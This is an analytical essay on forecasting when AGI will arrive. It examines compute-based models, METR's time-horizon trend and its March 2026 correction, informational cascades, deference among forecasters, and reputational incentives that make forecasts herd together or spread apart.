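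How much computation a developer can afford depends on its price and the developer's willingness to spend. Cotra's assumptions, described in the last section, put the largest training run of 2025 at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending doubles every two years and compute per dollar every two and a half. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the amount of computation required.

Purely as an illustration, suppose that 2025's algorithms would need 10³² FLOP and that the requirement halves every three years. The gap then closes by 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3, or about 1.23, doublings a year, which gives

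arrival = 2025 + log₂[10³² ÷ (4 × 10²⁶)] ÷ 1.23 ≈ 2039.5.

The date would be 2034 if the requirement were a hundred times smaller and about 2047 if it were a hundred times larger, partly because spending would reach its ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2041. Repeating the calculation over the whole range of requirements gives a probability for each year.

An error in one of the growth rates would affect every forecast made with the model. If algorithmic progress actually halved the requirement every 18 months, the date in the example would be 2036, three years earlier. Forecasts that used the slower rate would all be too late, even if the forecasters had long disagreed about the brain.

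According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra's median moved from around 2050 in 2020 to around 2040 in 2022, after algorithms and training runs had improved faster than she assumed. Others have since put newer trends into models like hers and got dates around 2030. Much of this movement comes from updating the inputs to one kind of model, though on a chart it would look like several forecasts converging on an early date.

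### What later models kept

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, keeps the comparison between the computation AI needs and the computation developers can afford. But algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much of the research AI can do, rather than at a rate fixed in advance, as in the illustration above. As AI takes over some research tasks, software and hardware improve faster, and the better AI that results takes over more tasks.

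A fixed speed-up would make little difference to the illustration. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from 2034, arrival would move from mid-2039 to mid-2038. The feedback loop matters more because the speed-up grows as AI improves. Davidson's main output is therefore the speed of "takeoff", the time from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues report that under many assumptions the transition to fully automated research takes a few years rather than decades. They add that this result depends mostly on the assumptions about automation, which are very uncertain.

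Epoch AI's Direct Approach replaces Cotra's biological estimates with scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's compute and its performance, to set an upper bound on the computation needed. It still projects investment, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. Its median forecast was around 2033 as of March 2026. The Direct Approach is therefore a separate check on Cotra's biological estimates, but a poor check on the assumption that investors will keep paying for larger training runs.

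The feedback loop also appears in Google DeepMind's paper on its safety plans. There, Shah and colleagues cite research on economic growth models when they call it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself. A reader might count this paper and Davidson's model as independent sources for the loop, but both may depend on similar growth equations.

### What the time horizon measures

METR's method starts from tasks rather than computation. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where no attempt succeeded, it estimates how long a person would need. Of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, only five had measured human times.

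An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. In its March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is only a tenth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.6.

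A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which AI usually finishes much faster than people do. It does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. In a January essay on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that many people misread it this way and overstate its precision.

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this exponential trend fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But the slope depends on the start date. On the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These estimates use overlapping data, so two forecasters who use different doubling times may still depend on the same tasks.

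The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range from one to four hours, where the best models were in 2025.

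### Two doubling times, two dates

Turning the trend into a date takes one more line:

date = release date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. To reach a working month of 160 hours, the horizon has to double 3.7 times. One forecaster might use METR's doubling time of 89 days, and another might use the four months reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but the doubling time in the original trend was about seven months, and four months is closer to the trend since 2023.

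| Doubling time | Working month (160 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days, the trend since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The first two forecasters differ by four months on the nearer target and eight on the further one. They used the same starting measurement and the same curve, so their similar answers for the working month don't independently confirm each other. METR warns in its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, so both dates assume that the trend holds well beyond the range METR could check.

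### How one correction moves many dates

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

If the horizon doubles every D days, a 20% cut delays every later date by

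D × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × D.

The delay is 29 days at a doubling time of 89 days, 39 days at four months and 63 days at 196 days. It is the same whether the target is a week or a year of work. Everyone who extrapolates from the corrected model should move their date in the same direction, whether or not they have spoken to each other.

The 20% cut can also flatten the trend, since it applies mostly to recent models. Suppose the trend covers two years of 89-day doublings and only the last point falls by 20%. A line through the first and last points gives a doubling time of about 93 days. If the cut lowered the last horizon from 15 hours to 12, the projected date for reaching a one-working-month horizon would slip by about six weeks instead of four.

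These changes are small compared with METR's other uncertainties. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for noise in the human times as well lowers it to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, the two adjustments would delay the working-month date by three and a half months at 89-day doublings. METR found that most of the reasonable alternatives it tried reduced recent 50% horizons, so forecasts that start from the headline figure may all be somewhat early. The doubling time has a larger effect, since using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 delays the working-month date by 13 months.

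A single new measurement can outweigh the correction. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She started from METR's estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, extended METR's trend to a little under 20 hours, and raised the result to allow for faster recent progress. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a horizon of about six and a half hours for it, but METR measured about 12. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, although the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

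In April, the AI Futures Project also cited METR's new data when it moved its dates forward to earlier years. The March correction should have delayed those dates slightly, but the rapid rise in horizons supported earlier ones. Cotra, who had built the best-known compute model, now works at METR. She and the project had both responded to the same measurement, although their forecasts could look like evidence from two research traditions.

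METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled had a similar effect, and it is harder for outsiders to check. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for attributing the bulk of the acceleration to AI, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

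Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the doubling as progress on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities based on many benchmarks. Someone who consulted METR about the pace of research and Epoch AI about capabilities might therefore have relied partly on the same source for both.

### Are surveys, markets and models independent?

Sarma and colleagues' argument from the shared shift in surveys, prediction markets and compute models is much stronger if the three shifts are independent. Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2040, and that each method is twice as likely to shift if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Three independent shifts would raise the probability to about 89%. If all three methods reflect the same piece of evidence, it would rise only to about 67%.

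The RAND review itself gives reasons to doubt that the methods are independent. It warns that forecasters and laboratories "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors". It also describes compute-based forecasting as a young field with few independent models. Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on the review, as did Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly. Such feedback is normal practice, but it shows how small the field is.

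The review also cites as support "an independent European policy assessment" that described AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. This support is weaker than it sounds because, according to the review, the assessment considered the same evidence, and the reference list gives RAND as its publisher.

Still, METR's time horizons cannot explain the whole shift. Cotra revised her median in 2022, and AI Impacts recorded its largest move towards earlier dates in 2023, but METR released its first time horizons only in March 2025. The early shifts probably came from the rapid improvement of language models, which everyone could see.

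That makes the shift good evidence that AI improved faster than people had expected. It is weaker evidence for any particular arrival date, because the methods may share an assumption about how better language models lead to AGI. Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the robustness of the shift as high and that of specific predicted years as low.

### What would count as independence

Different authors, or even different methods, are not enough. A more useful test is to ask whether one mistake could throw off both forecasts.

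| Possible mistake | Forecasts it would affect |
|---|---|
| Estimates of the brain's computing capacity are far too low | Biological anchors, and Davidson's model if it takes its requirement from biology |
| Investors stop paying for larger training runs | Biological anchors, Davidson's model, the Direct Approach, Whitfill and colleagues |
| METR's long tasks are easier than their estimated human times imply | Cotra's forecast for 2026, AI Futures dates that use time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues |
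| Skill at tasks with checkable answers does not carry over to messier work | The same forecasts, and many others based on benchmarks |
| Language models cannot lead to AGI | All of these, and probably the surveys and Metaculus |

By this test, a biological model and a time-horizon model are fairly independent on how capable AI must become, but much less so on whether investment will continue. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about the link between compute and time horizons, a slowdown in compute would disrupt both trends, so they should not count as separate confirmations that progress will continue.

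The mistake about checkable answers is the easiest to investigate now. In the OpenAI data that Naam used, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This disagreement is informative because an error in METR's task suite would not affect OpenAI's data, though those data could be misleading too, since OpenAI chose what to record and publish.

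METR has begun to test the same assumption. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

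### The cost of avoiding a shared measurement

Forecasters still have good reason to use METR's results. A measurement may be popular because it is the best available, and ignoring it just to be different would throw away information. Cotra considers METR's software tasks some of the hardest and best in the field. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, and it disclosed and corrected the March error itself. A widely used measurement is more likely to attract this kind of scrutiny than a private estimate.

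Suppose three forecasters all use a measurement that leaves their dates with a typical error of three years. Averaging their dates does not reduce the error, because all three share it. If each switched to a separate but poorer measurement with a typical error of eight years, their forecasts would be more independent, but the average would be less accurate, with a typical error of 8/√3, or about 4.6 years.

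Adding a measurement is better than replacing one. If the forecasters kept the shared measurement and gave a single new one the weight its precision deserved, the typical error would be

1 ÷ √(1/3² + 1/8²) ≈ 2.8 years.

The gain is small because the new measurement is poor. If its typical error were four years instead of eight, the combined error would fall to 2.4 years. Data from inside several AI companies, collected by outsiders and covering work without checkable answers, might reduce the error that much, but most of it is still private.

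## How forecasters copy one another

A forecaster copies another when she sees his date and moves her own towards it without checking the evidence behind it. She may be right to do so if he knows more than she does, but anyone who treats her forecast as independent will overestimate how much evidence there is. Forecasters can also agree without seeing each other's dates if they share a model or a measurement.

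### Informational cascades

Two papers from 1992 showed that sensible people can make the wrong choice by copying one another: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not why. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh anything one person could know privately. Everyone after that point follows the earlier choices, so their own evidence never becomes public.

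Suppose people are asked in turn whether AGI will arrive soon or late, each hearing the earlier answers, and the two outcomes are initially equally likely. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced reports her own signal. Ada and Ben both report "soon". Cleo's own signal is "late", but she can infer that both of theirs were "soon", since Ben would have said "late" if his signal had differed from Ada's. One of their signals cancels hers, and the other leaves a 70% chance that "soon" is right, so she reports "soon" too.

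The fourth person knows that Cleo would have said "soon" whatever her signal was, so the fourth person learns nothing from Cleo's report and faces the same choice Cleo did. A hundred further reports of "soon" would add no information to the first two.

A cascade begins when one answer is ahead by two, usually within the first few reports. The chance that it settles on the wrong answer is

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 15.5%.

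If 21 people instead wrote down their signals before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 2.6% of the time. A cascade of any length is only slightly more reliable than a majority vote of five independent people. If people with balanced evidence toss a coin, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. A newcomer whose signal is right 90% of the time should trust it over any number of reports in a cascade, since her odds of nine to one are higher than the 5.4 to one that the first two signals provide. Strong public evidence can also overturn a cascade, so many forecasters quickly revising their dates after such evidence doesn't show that they were thinking independently before it.

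### Why dates reveal more than yes or no

A strict cascade is less likely when people publish numbers, because a date would show how close Cleo came to saying "late", while "soon" does not. In the earlier example, Ada's research pointed to 2032, Ben's to 2038 and Cleo's to 2044. If all three are equally reliable and nobody knows anything else, Ben should publish 2035 after seeing Ada's date. Cleo can work out that Ben's own research pointed to 2038, so she should publish 2038, the average of all three. The consensus keeps improving because each person can use the evidence of everyone before them.

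People often give answers such as "short timelines" or "the 2030s", which reveal less than a specific date. Decisions also reveal less. When a funder starts planning for AGI by 2030, others see the choice but not how close the decision was. Decisions like these could cascade even if published dates did not.

Precise dates can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how the forecasters arrived at them. If Cleo assumes Ben's 2035 comes from his own research, she will average 2032, 2035 and 2044 and publish 2037. This is double counting, or treating a derived opinion as fresh evidence, because she counts Ada's research once in Ada's date and again in Ben's.

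The error is only a year here, but the habit does more damage in a long line of forecasters. If everyone gives her own research the same weight as each date already published, then half of every later date comes from Ada's research, a sixth from Ben's and a twelfth from Cleo's. The kth forecaster's research has a weight of

1 ÷ [k(k + 1)]

in every date after her own. If 21 people forecast this way, and each one's research is typically off by ten years, the average of their published dates is typically off by 5.6 years. The average of their separate research would be off by only 2.2. The 21 double-counting forecasters are worth about three independent ones, although their later dates would be close together and look like a strong consensus.

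Readers can count the same forecast more than once even when every writer names its source. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Sarma and colleagues also give about 2033 as the Metaculus median for early 2026, and they cite the 80,000 Hours review as evidence that expectations have shifted. A reader who finds 2033 on Metaculus and in both publications could mistake the Metaculus crowd's forecast for three separate ones.

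Surveys can hide the influence of earlier forecasters. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) discusses the example of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil's arguments that a "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was near, and relied on expert surveys instead. But Singularitarian ideas were already widespread in the AI community, and people who took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The surveys may therefore have reintroduced the ideas Bostrom had rejected, now with "an air of scientific credibility".

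The make-up of one such survey gives this argument some support. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey came from the list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. It distinguishes AGI specialists from researchers who build programs for narrow tasks, and conjectures that experts outside AGI would give more cautious dates. But nobody asked the respondents where their dates came from, so the extent of Vinge's or Kurzweil's influence on them is unknown.

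### Do most dates come from ten people?

Sam Clarke's October 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, raised a similar worry about informal conversation. He suspected that few people who state a date have worked it out themselves, and that people rarely explain how they got their dates. They might then be treating each other's dates as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

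Clarke thought this could make people overconfident, because they would keep hearing the same views and conclude that the question was nearly settled. Groups that talk mostly among themselves might also converge without good reason. And if people don't discuss whom they defer to, they don't have to check whether the choice makes sense.

The figure of ten was only an illustration. Suppose 200 people each take their date from one of ten independent researchers, who are typically off by ten years. If each researcher has 20 followers, the average of the 200 dates is typically off by 3.2 years. A reader who thought all 200 were independent would expect an error of only 0.7 years. Heavy reliance on one researcher can increase the error as much as having few sources does. If half of the 200 follow one researcher and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the typical error rises to 5.3 years.

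Some replies to Clarke's post discussed what should count as deference. Clarke said that someone who uses an argument they heard and found persuasive is not deferring, because people need not form independent impressions in isolation. On this view, 200 people could learn their arguments from ten researchers without deferring to any of them. They would add little new evidence, but they might catch mistakes in those arguments.

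Another commenter doubted that people can tell whether an argument persuaded them or they deferred to the person making it. Someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI in some number of years may believe the reasons convinced her, when she really trusted the speaker. She also hears a filtered set of arguments, because people tend to pass on the ones that support their own view. If this is right, people defer to others more than they say or realize.

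A further reply pointed out that people may also react against someone. If Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, says that current systems cannot lead to AGI, people who distrust him might expect AGI even sooner in response. He would then have influenced all their dates, but a list of the people they follow would not include him.

One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain level of capability, because smart people they trusted had said so. He asked a couple of those smart people, who said the forecast had come from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The commenter no longer remembered what the capability was, but he recalled that it arrived about a year later. An anecdote from memory is weak evidence about how common such chains are. It illustrates that a copied forecast can be right if its source is well informed, even though a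 dozen people repeating it provide no more evidence than one.

### The deference survey of 2022

Clarke also asked people whom they deferred to, and reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023). In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often discuss AI risk, ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could include themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

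The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone ranked below them. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall pattern stayed the same.

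He then grouped sources that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model in a cluster named after Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a third by himself. Three of the five most frequently named people were therefore in the same cluster, and a respondent who named all three was likely listing people with closely related views.

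The results partly support Clarke's suspicion. A few people clearly had a large influence, but respondents named more sources than Clarke had expected, and more of them relied on their own views. He suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones. If so, the answers understate how concentrated the influence was. Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys had less influence than he had expected.

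These answers should not be generalised far. Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not represent even the users of the two forums. They ranked their sources but did not say how much weight they gave each one, and they may have differed on what counted as deference rather than an independent impression. Clarke thought that people with views of their own might have been keener to respond, "because it's cool to say you have inside views". One commenter added that anonymity would not solve this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. The share who said they relied on themselves is therefore probably too high.

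The survey is also now mainly of historical interest, because respondents answered it before ChatGPT's release and more than two years before METR published its first time horizons. Later evidence is less direct. The example of the commenter who first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland in 2026 suggests that people still use prominent forecasters as reference points, but he is only one person.

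There is also evidence that seeing other people's forecasts is not enough to make everyone converge. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments for months. According to Sarma and colleagues, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risks at the end. However, the disagreement was about risk rather than arrival dates, and people may defer more readily to colleagues than to a rival group.

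### A finding that outlived its correction

People seldom cite a source when they adopt someone else's date, so copied dates are hard to document. Copied research findings are easier to trace, including one mistaken finding about AI forecasts. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala wrote in their abstract that expert predictions of AI were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". A follow-up post, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, described this as little difference in "predictive accuracy", although most of the predictions could not yet be scored.

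On 17 May 2016 Grace published the correction described earlier, in which she traced the comparison with non-experts to a misread spreadsheet column. She had hoped to reclassify the predictors properly first, but published without doing so to stop anyone from relying on the mistake.

At least two prominent reports have relied on it since. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that expert predictions "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", closely following the wording of the 2012 abstract. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues quoted the abstract when they discussed whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated. Neither passage mentions the correction.

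Sarma and colleagues each reviewed every citation independently, partly with the help of language models. But this kind of check mainly establishes that the source exists and matches the quotation, as it does here. The correction is on the AI Impacts website, so someone who checked only the original paper would not see it.

The mistake barely weakens the main conclusions of either report. Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody can yet measure forecasters' accuracy on AGI, which is true whether or not experts and non-experts predict alike. Shah and colleagues use the finding to urge caution about any particular forecast, and the wide disagreement among experts supports that caution by itself. But a reader who saw the claim in both reports might think two organisations had confirmed it, when both were repeating the same error.

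Both reports copied a finding from Armstrong and Sotala, but neither took an arrival date from them. Two examples are too few to estimate what share of later writers repeated the error, but they show that a mistaken claim about forecasting can still circulate ten years after its authors accepted the correction.

### When deference improves accuracy

Copying can make an individual forecast more accurate but the consensus less accurate. Suppose a specialist's date is typically off by 10 years, and twenty other forecasters each do their own research and get dates that are typically off by 15. If all the errors are unrelated, each of the twenty would make her own forecast most accurate by giving the specialist's date a weight of 69% and her own date 31%. The table compares this weighting with two simpler policies.

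| What the twenty publish | Typical error of each date | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Their own research | 15 years | 3.4 years |
| The best mix of their own research and the specialist's date | 8.3 years | 7.0 years |
| The specialist's date | 10 years | 10 years |

A forecaster who needs one good date for her own plans should combine her own research with the specialist's forecast. But someone who wants to learn from all twenty forecasters would much rather see dates based only on each forecaster's own research, because every combined date contains the specialist's error and averaging them does not remove it.

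This advantage depends on the twenty having separate evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all use the same database, the average of the forecasts from their own research is typically off by 10.9 years. The specialist alone would then be slightly more accurate than that average. Many AI forecasts share data and models, so a field in which nobody deferred might gain less than the table suggests.

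Pure deference can also be the best policy for an individual. A forecaster's own research deserves no weight if the correlation between her errors and the specialist's is at least

specialist's typical error ÷ her own typical error,

which is two-thirds in this example. Someone who has spent half an hour changing a few inputs to the specialist's model may well be in this position. Her date will differ a little from the specialist's, but the difference is probably noise.

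Deferring to better forecasters assumes that people know who they are. Past scores can help identify them on questions that resolve within a year, but no such scores exist for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. People who defer to others on arrival dates therefore rely largely on reputation and on how convincing someone sounds.

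A copied forecast can also go out of date. Anyone who adopted Cotra's 2020 median and missed her 2022 revision would have kept repeating a forecast she no longer believed.

### Separating evidence from deference

Forecasters could avoid much of the conflict in the table by publishing both an independent impression, the date they would give if they ignored what others believe, and an overall view, which accounts for other people's forecasts. Cleo might say that she would forecast 2044 from her own research, but that she plans for 2038 because Ada and Ben expect AGI sooner. Readers could then average the independent impressions without counting anyone twice, and Cleo could still act on the more accurate date.

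This advice is hard to follow. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that the two views tend to blend over time. A forecaster who has spent years discussing AI with colleagues may not know what she would have thought without those discussions. She can at least say which data and models she used, so that readers can see which of them other forecasts also rely on.

Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to, and how. His examples include one speaker who just follows Cotra, because nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much, and another who has no independent view and no idea whom to trust. A third has put her own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, and does not know whether she accepts all its assumptions. Each of these statements takes only a sentence or two. If five people say they are following Cotra, a reader knows to count Cotra's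 forecast only once.

Naming a source helps less when the source is also deferring to someone. If Ben follows Ada, Ada follows Cleo, and Cleo follows Ben, each can honestly name a source even though none of them has evidence. People may also be unwilling to name a source. One commenter said that when he asked people whose views their dates were based on, they often did not reply.

A forecasting platform can also hide the crowd's forecast until a user has given her own. Metaculus has hidden it for an opening period on some questions. Hiding the forecast helps most when a question is new. The Metaculus question on AGI has nearly 2,000 responses, and its median has appeared in so many articles that most people who follow the subject would see it even if the site hid it.

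Hiding the crowd's forecast permanently would also deprive users of useful information, making their forecasts less accurate for the same reason that the twenty forecasters in the table do worse when they ignore the specialist. A compromise is to ask users for a forecast both before and after they see the crowd's, and to keep both answers. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, works roughly this way. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 review that found 13 Delphi studies of the future of AI from the previous decade. If researchers published the first-round answers alongside the final ones, readers could see how much of the final agreement existed before the experts saw the group's answers.

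If people misjudge what their peers think, they may move towards a consensus that does not exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked participants to estimate the chance that digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience, would exist by 2040, and to guess the median answer in their own group. The non-experts' average guess was 32%, very close to the true median of 31.5%, but there were only four of them. The survey's organisers suggest that social or professional pressure could lead people to misjudge their peers by discouraging them from voicing short timelines, which makes such views seem rarer than they are.

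Language models may become another source of copied forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a projection that language models will match superforecasters on a broad set of questions around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. These models learn from published text, which includes many predictions about AGI, so their dates may repeat the existing consensus. Hiding the Metaculus median from them during the exercise would do little to prevent this.

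Experiments could measure how much forecasters copy one another. A platform could have a random half of its users answer before seeing the crowd's forecast, then compare how widely each half's answers vary. If answers varied much more among the users who hadn't seen the forecast, seeing it would account for some of the agreement among the others. On questions that resolve quickly, the platform could also check which half's average was more accurate.

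A commenter on Clarke's post suggested an experiment in which researchers would ask individuals for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. The commenter cited a simple benchmark for people who have no other evidence, which is to multiply their own odds by the other person's. Someone who gives a 70% chance and hears 70% from a person with separate evidence should move to about 84%, because (7/3) × (7/3) gives odds of about 5.4 to one. If the other person was only repeating the first forecast, the estimate should stay at 70%. Researchers could test whether people allow for this difference by telling some participants that the second forecast was independent and others that it was copied.

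## How concern for reputation pulls forecasts together or apart

A forecaster may do her own research, copy nobody and still publish a date she doesn't believe, because other people will judge her by it. She may move her forecast towards the date everyone already expects in order to seem well informed, or away from it in the hope of being the only person who got it right.

Suppose public information points to AGI in 2040, while Dora's own research points to 2030. Both sources are typically off by ten years, so she weights them equally and expects 2035. The date she publishes depends on how her audience rewards her.

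### Appearing well informed

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational theory, a forecaster gains when her audience believes that her private research is precise. Neither she nor her audience knows in advance how precise it is. When the outcome arrives, the audience compares it with what she seems to have found in her research, and rates her more highly the closer the two are.

The audience can't see her research, but it can work backwards from her forecast. If it believes she is honest, it infers

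private signal = [(τ + ν)f − νμ]/τ,

where f is her forecast, μ is the public expectation, and τ and ν are the precisions of her research and of the public information. With equal precisions this is 2f − μ, so a forecast of 2035 tells the audience that her research pointed to 2030. But Dora herself thinks AGI will arrive around 2035, so she expects her research to look five years out. She would make a better impression if the audience thought her research had pointed to 2035, and she can create that impression by publishing 2037.5.

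In general, a trusted forecaster who cares only about reputation gives her own research the square of the weight she would give it if she were honest. Dora's weight, for example, falls from a half to a quarter. She herds without looking at anyone else's forecast, even though her audience wants only to find accurate people. Marinovic and colleagues attribute the conflict between forecaster and audience to public information. The audience removes this information from her forecast to judge her research, while she wants to use it to make her research look better.

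A forecaster has no reputational incentive to herd if there is no public information or if her own research is perfect. The incentive also disappears if her audience commits to judging the published forecast by its distance from the outcome, because the honest forecast has the smallest expected error. A forecasting platform with a fixed accuracy score is therefore less likely to cause this kind of herding than an employer or journalist who is trying to work out how clever she is.

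### Why forecasts become vague

Shading works only if the audience takes the forecast at face value. If the audience expects Dora to turn 2035 into 2037.5, it can undo the change and recover her signal of 2030. She then has a reason to change her forecast again. Whatever rule the audience uses to recover her exact signal, she will want to appear to have had a different signal, so exact dates stop being credible.

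Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a cruder message can still be credible. Dora reports "early" if her research points to a date before 2040 and "late" if it points to a later one. She has no reason to lie, because anyone whose research points to a date before 2040 also expects AGI before 2040, and would rather have the audience think their research pointed to an early date. With the precisions in the example, a sensible audience would take "early" to mean about 2034 and "late" to mean about 2046.

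These translated forecasts contain less information than honest dates, though they are not biased towards 2040. Someone who relies on public information alone is typically off by 10 years. Dora's honest date would reduce that error to 7.1 years, while "early" reduces it only to 8.3. There is also an equilibrium in which she says the same thing whatever she has found and the audience ignores her.

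Even a forecaster who only has to answer yes or no may misreport her evidence if public opinion strongly favours one answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse a question with two possible answers and a forecaster whose evidence is known to be right a certain share of the time on average. If that share is 70%, she can report honestly only when the public probability of each answer is between 30% and 70%. Suppose the public gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030. A forecaster whose evidence points to "yes" still thinks "no" is more likely to be right, so it is better for her reputation to pretend that her evidence pointed to "no".

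Competition doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters who care about their standing relative to others behave as they would alone, if their evidence is independent and their payoff is an expected value rather than a prize for coming first.

### Winning a contest

A prize for coming first has the opposite effect. In the contest theory of Ottaviani and Sørensen, many forecasters publish at once, and whoever is closest to the outcome takes the prize. Anyone who ties shares it. A forecaster's expected prize is proportional to

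her chance of being right ÷ the number of rivals who would also be right.

If Dora's rivals are all honest and she moves her date from 2035 to 2034, her chance of being exactly right falls by only 1%, because her beliefs peak at 2035 and the curve is nearly flat there. But the number of rivals who would share the prize falls by about 5%, since most of them are closer to 2040. She therefore gains by moving, and keeps gaining with further moves until she reaches 2030, the date from her research alone.

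Her rivals have the same incentive to exaggerate. When they do, their forecasts cluster less closely around 2040, so Dora gains less by avoiding them. In equilibrium, everyone gives their private research a weight of about 0.62, compared with the 0.5 an honest forecast would use, and Dora publishes 2033.8.

Contests can create disagreement even when all the forecasters believe the same thing. Marinovic and colleagues describe a result by Laster and colleagues for forecasters who have only public information. When many of them compete, the distribution of their published forecasts matches the probability distribution they all share. If everyone gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving after 2060, about a tenth of them would publish dates after 2060, though none would think such a date was the best single guess.

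### When both incentives apply

Most forecasters probably want both a good reputation and the occasional triumph. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two by raising the reputational payoff to the power δ and the contest payoff to the power 1 − δ, then multiplying them. The strength of reputation relative to competition is θ = δ/(1 − δ). In equilibrium,

forecast = (1 − α)μ + αs,

where s is the private signal and

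α = [√(τ(4ν + τ) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ]/(2ν).

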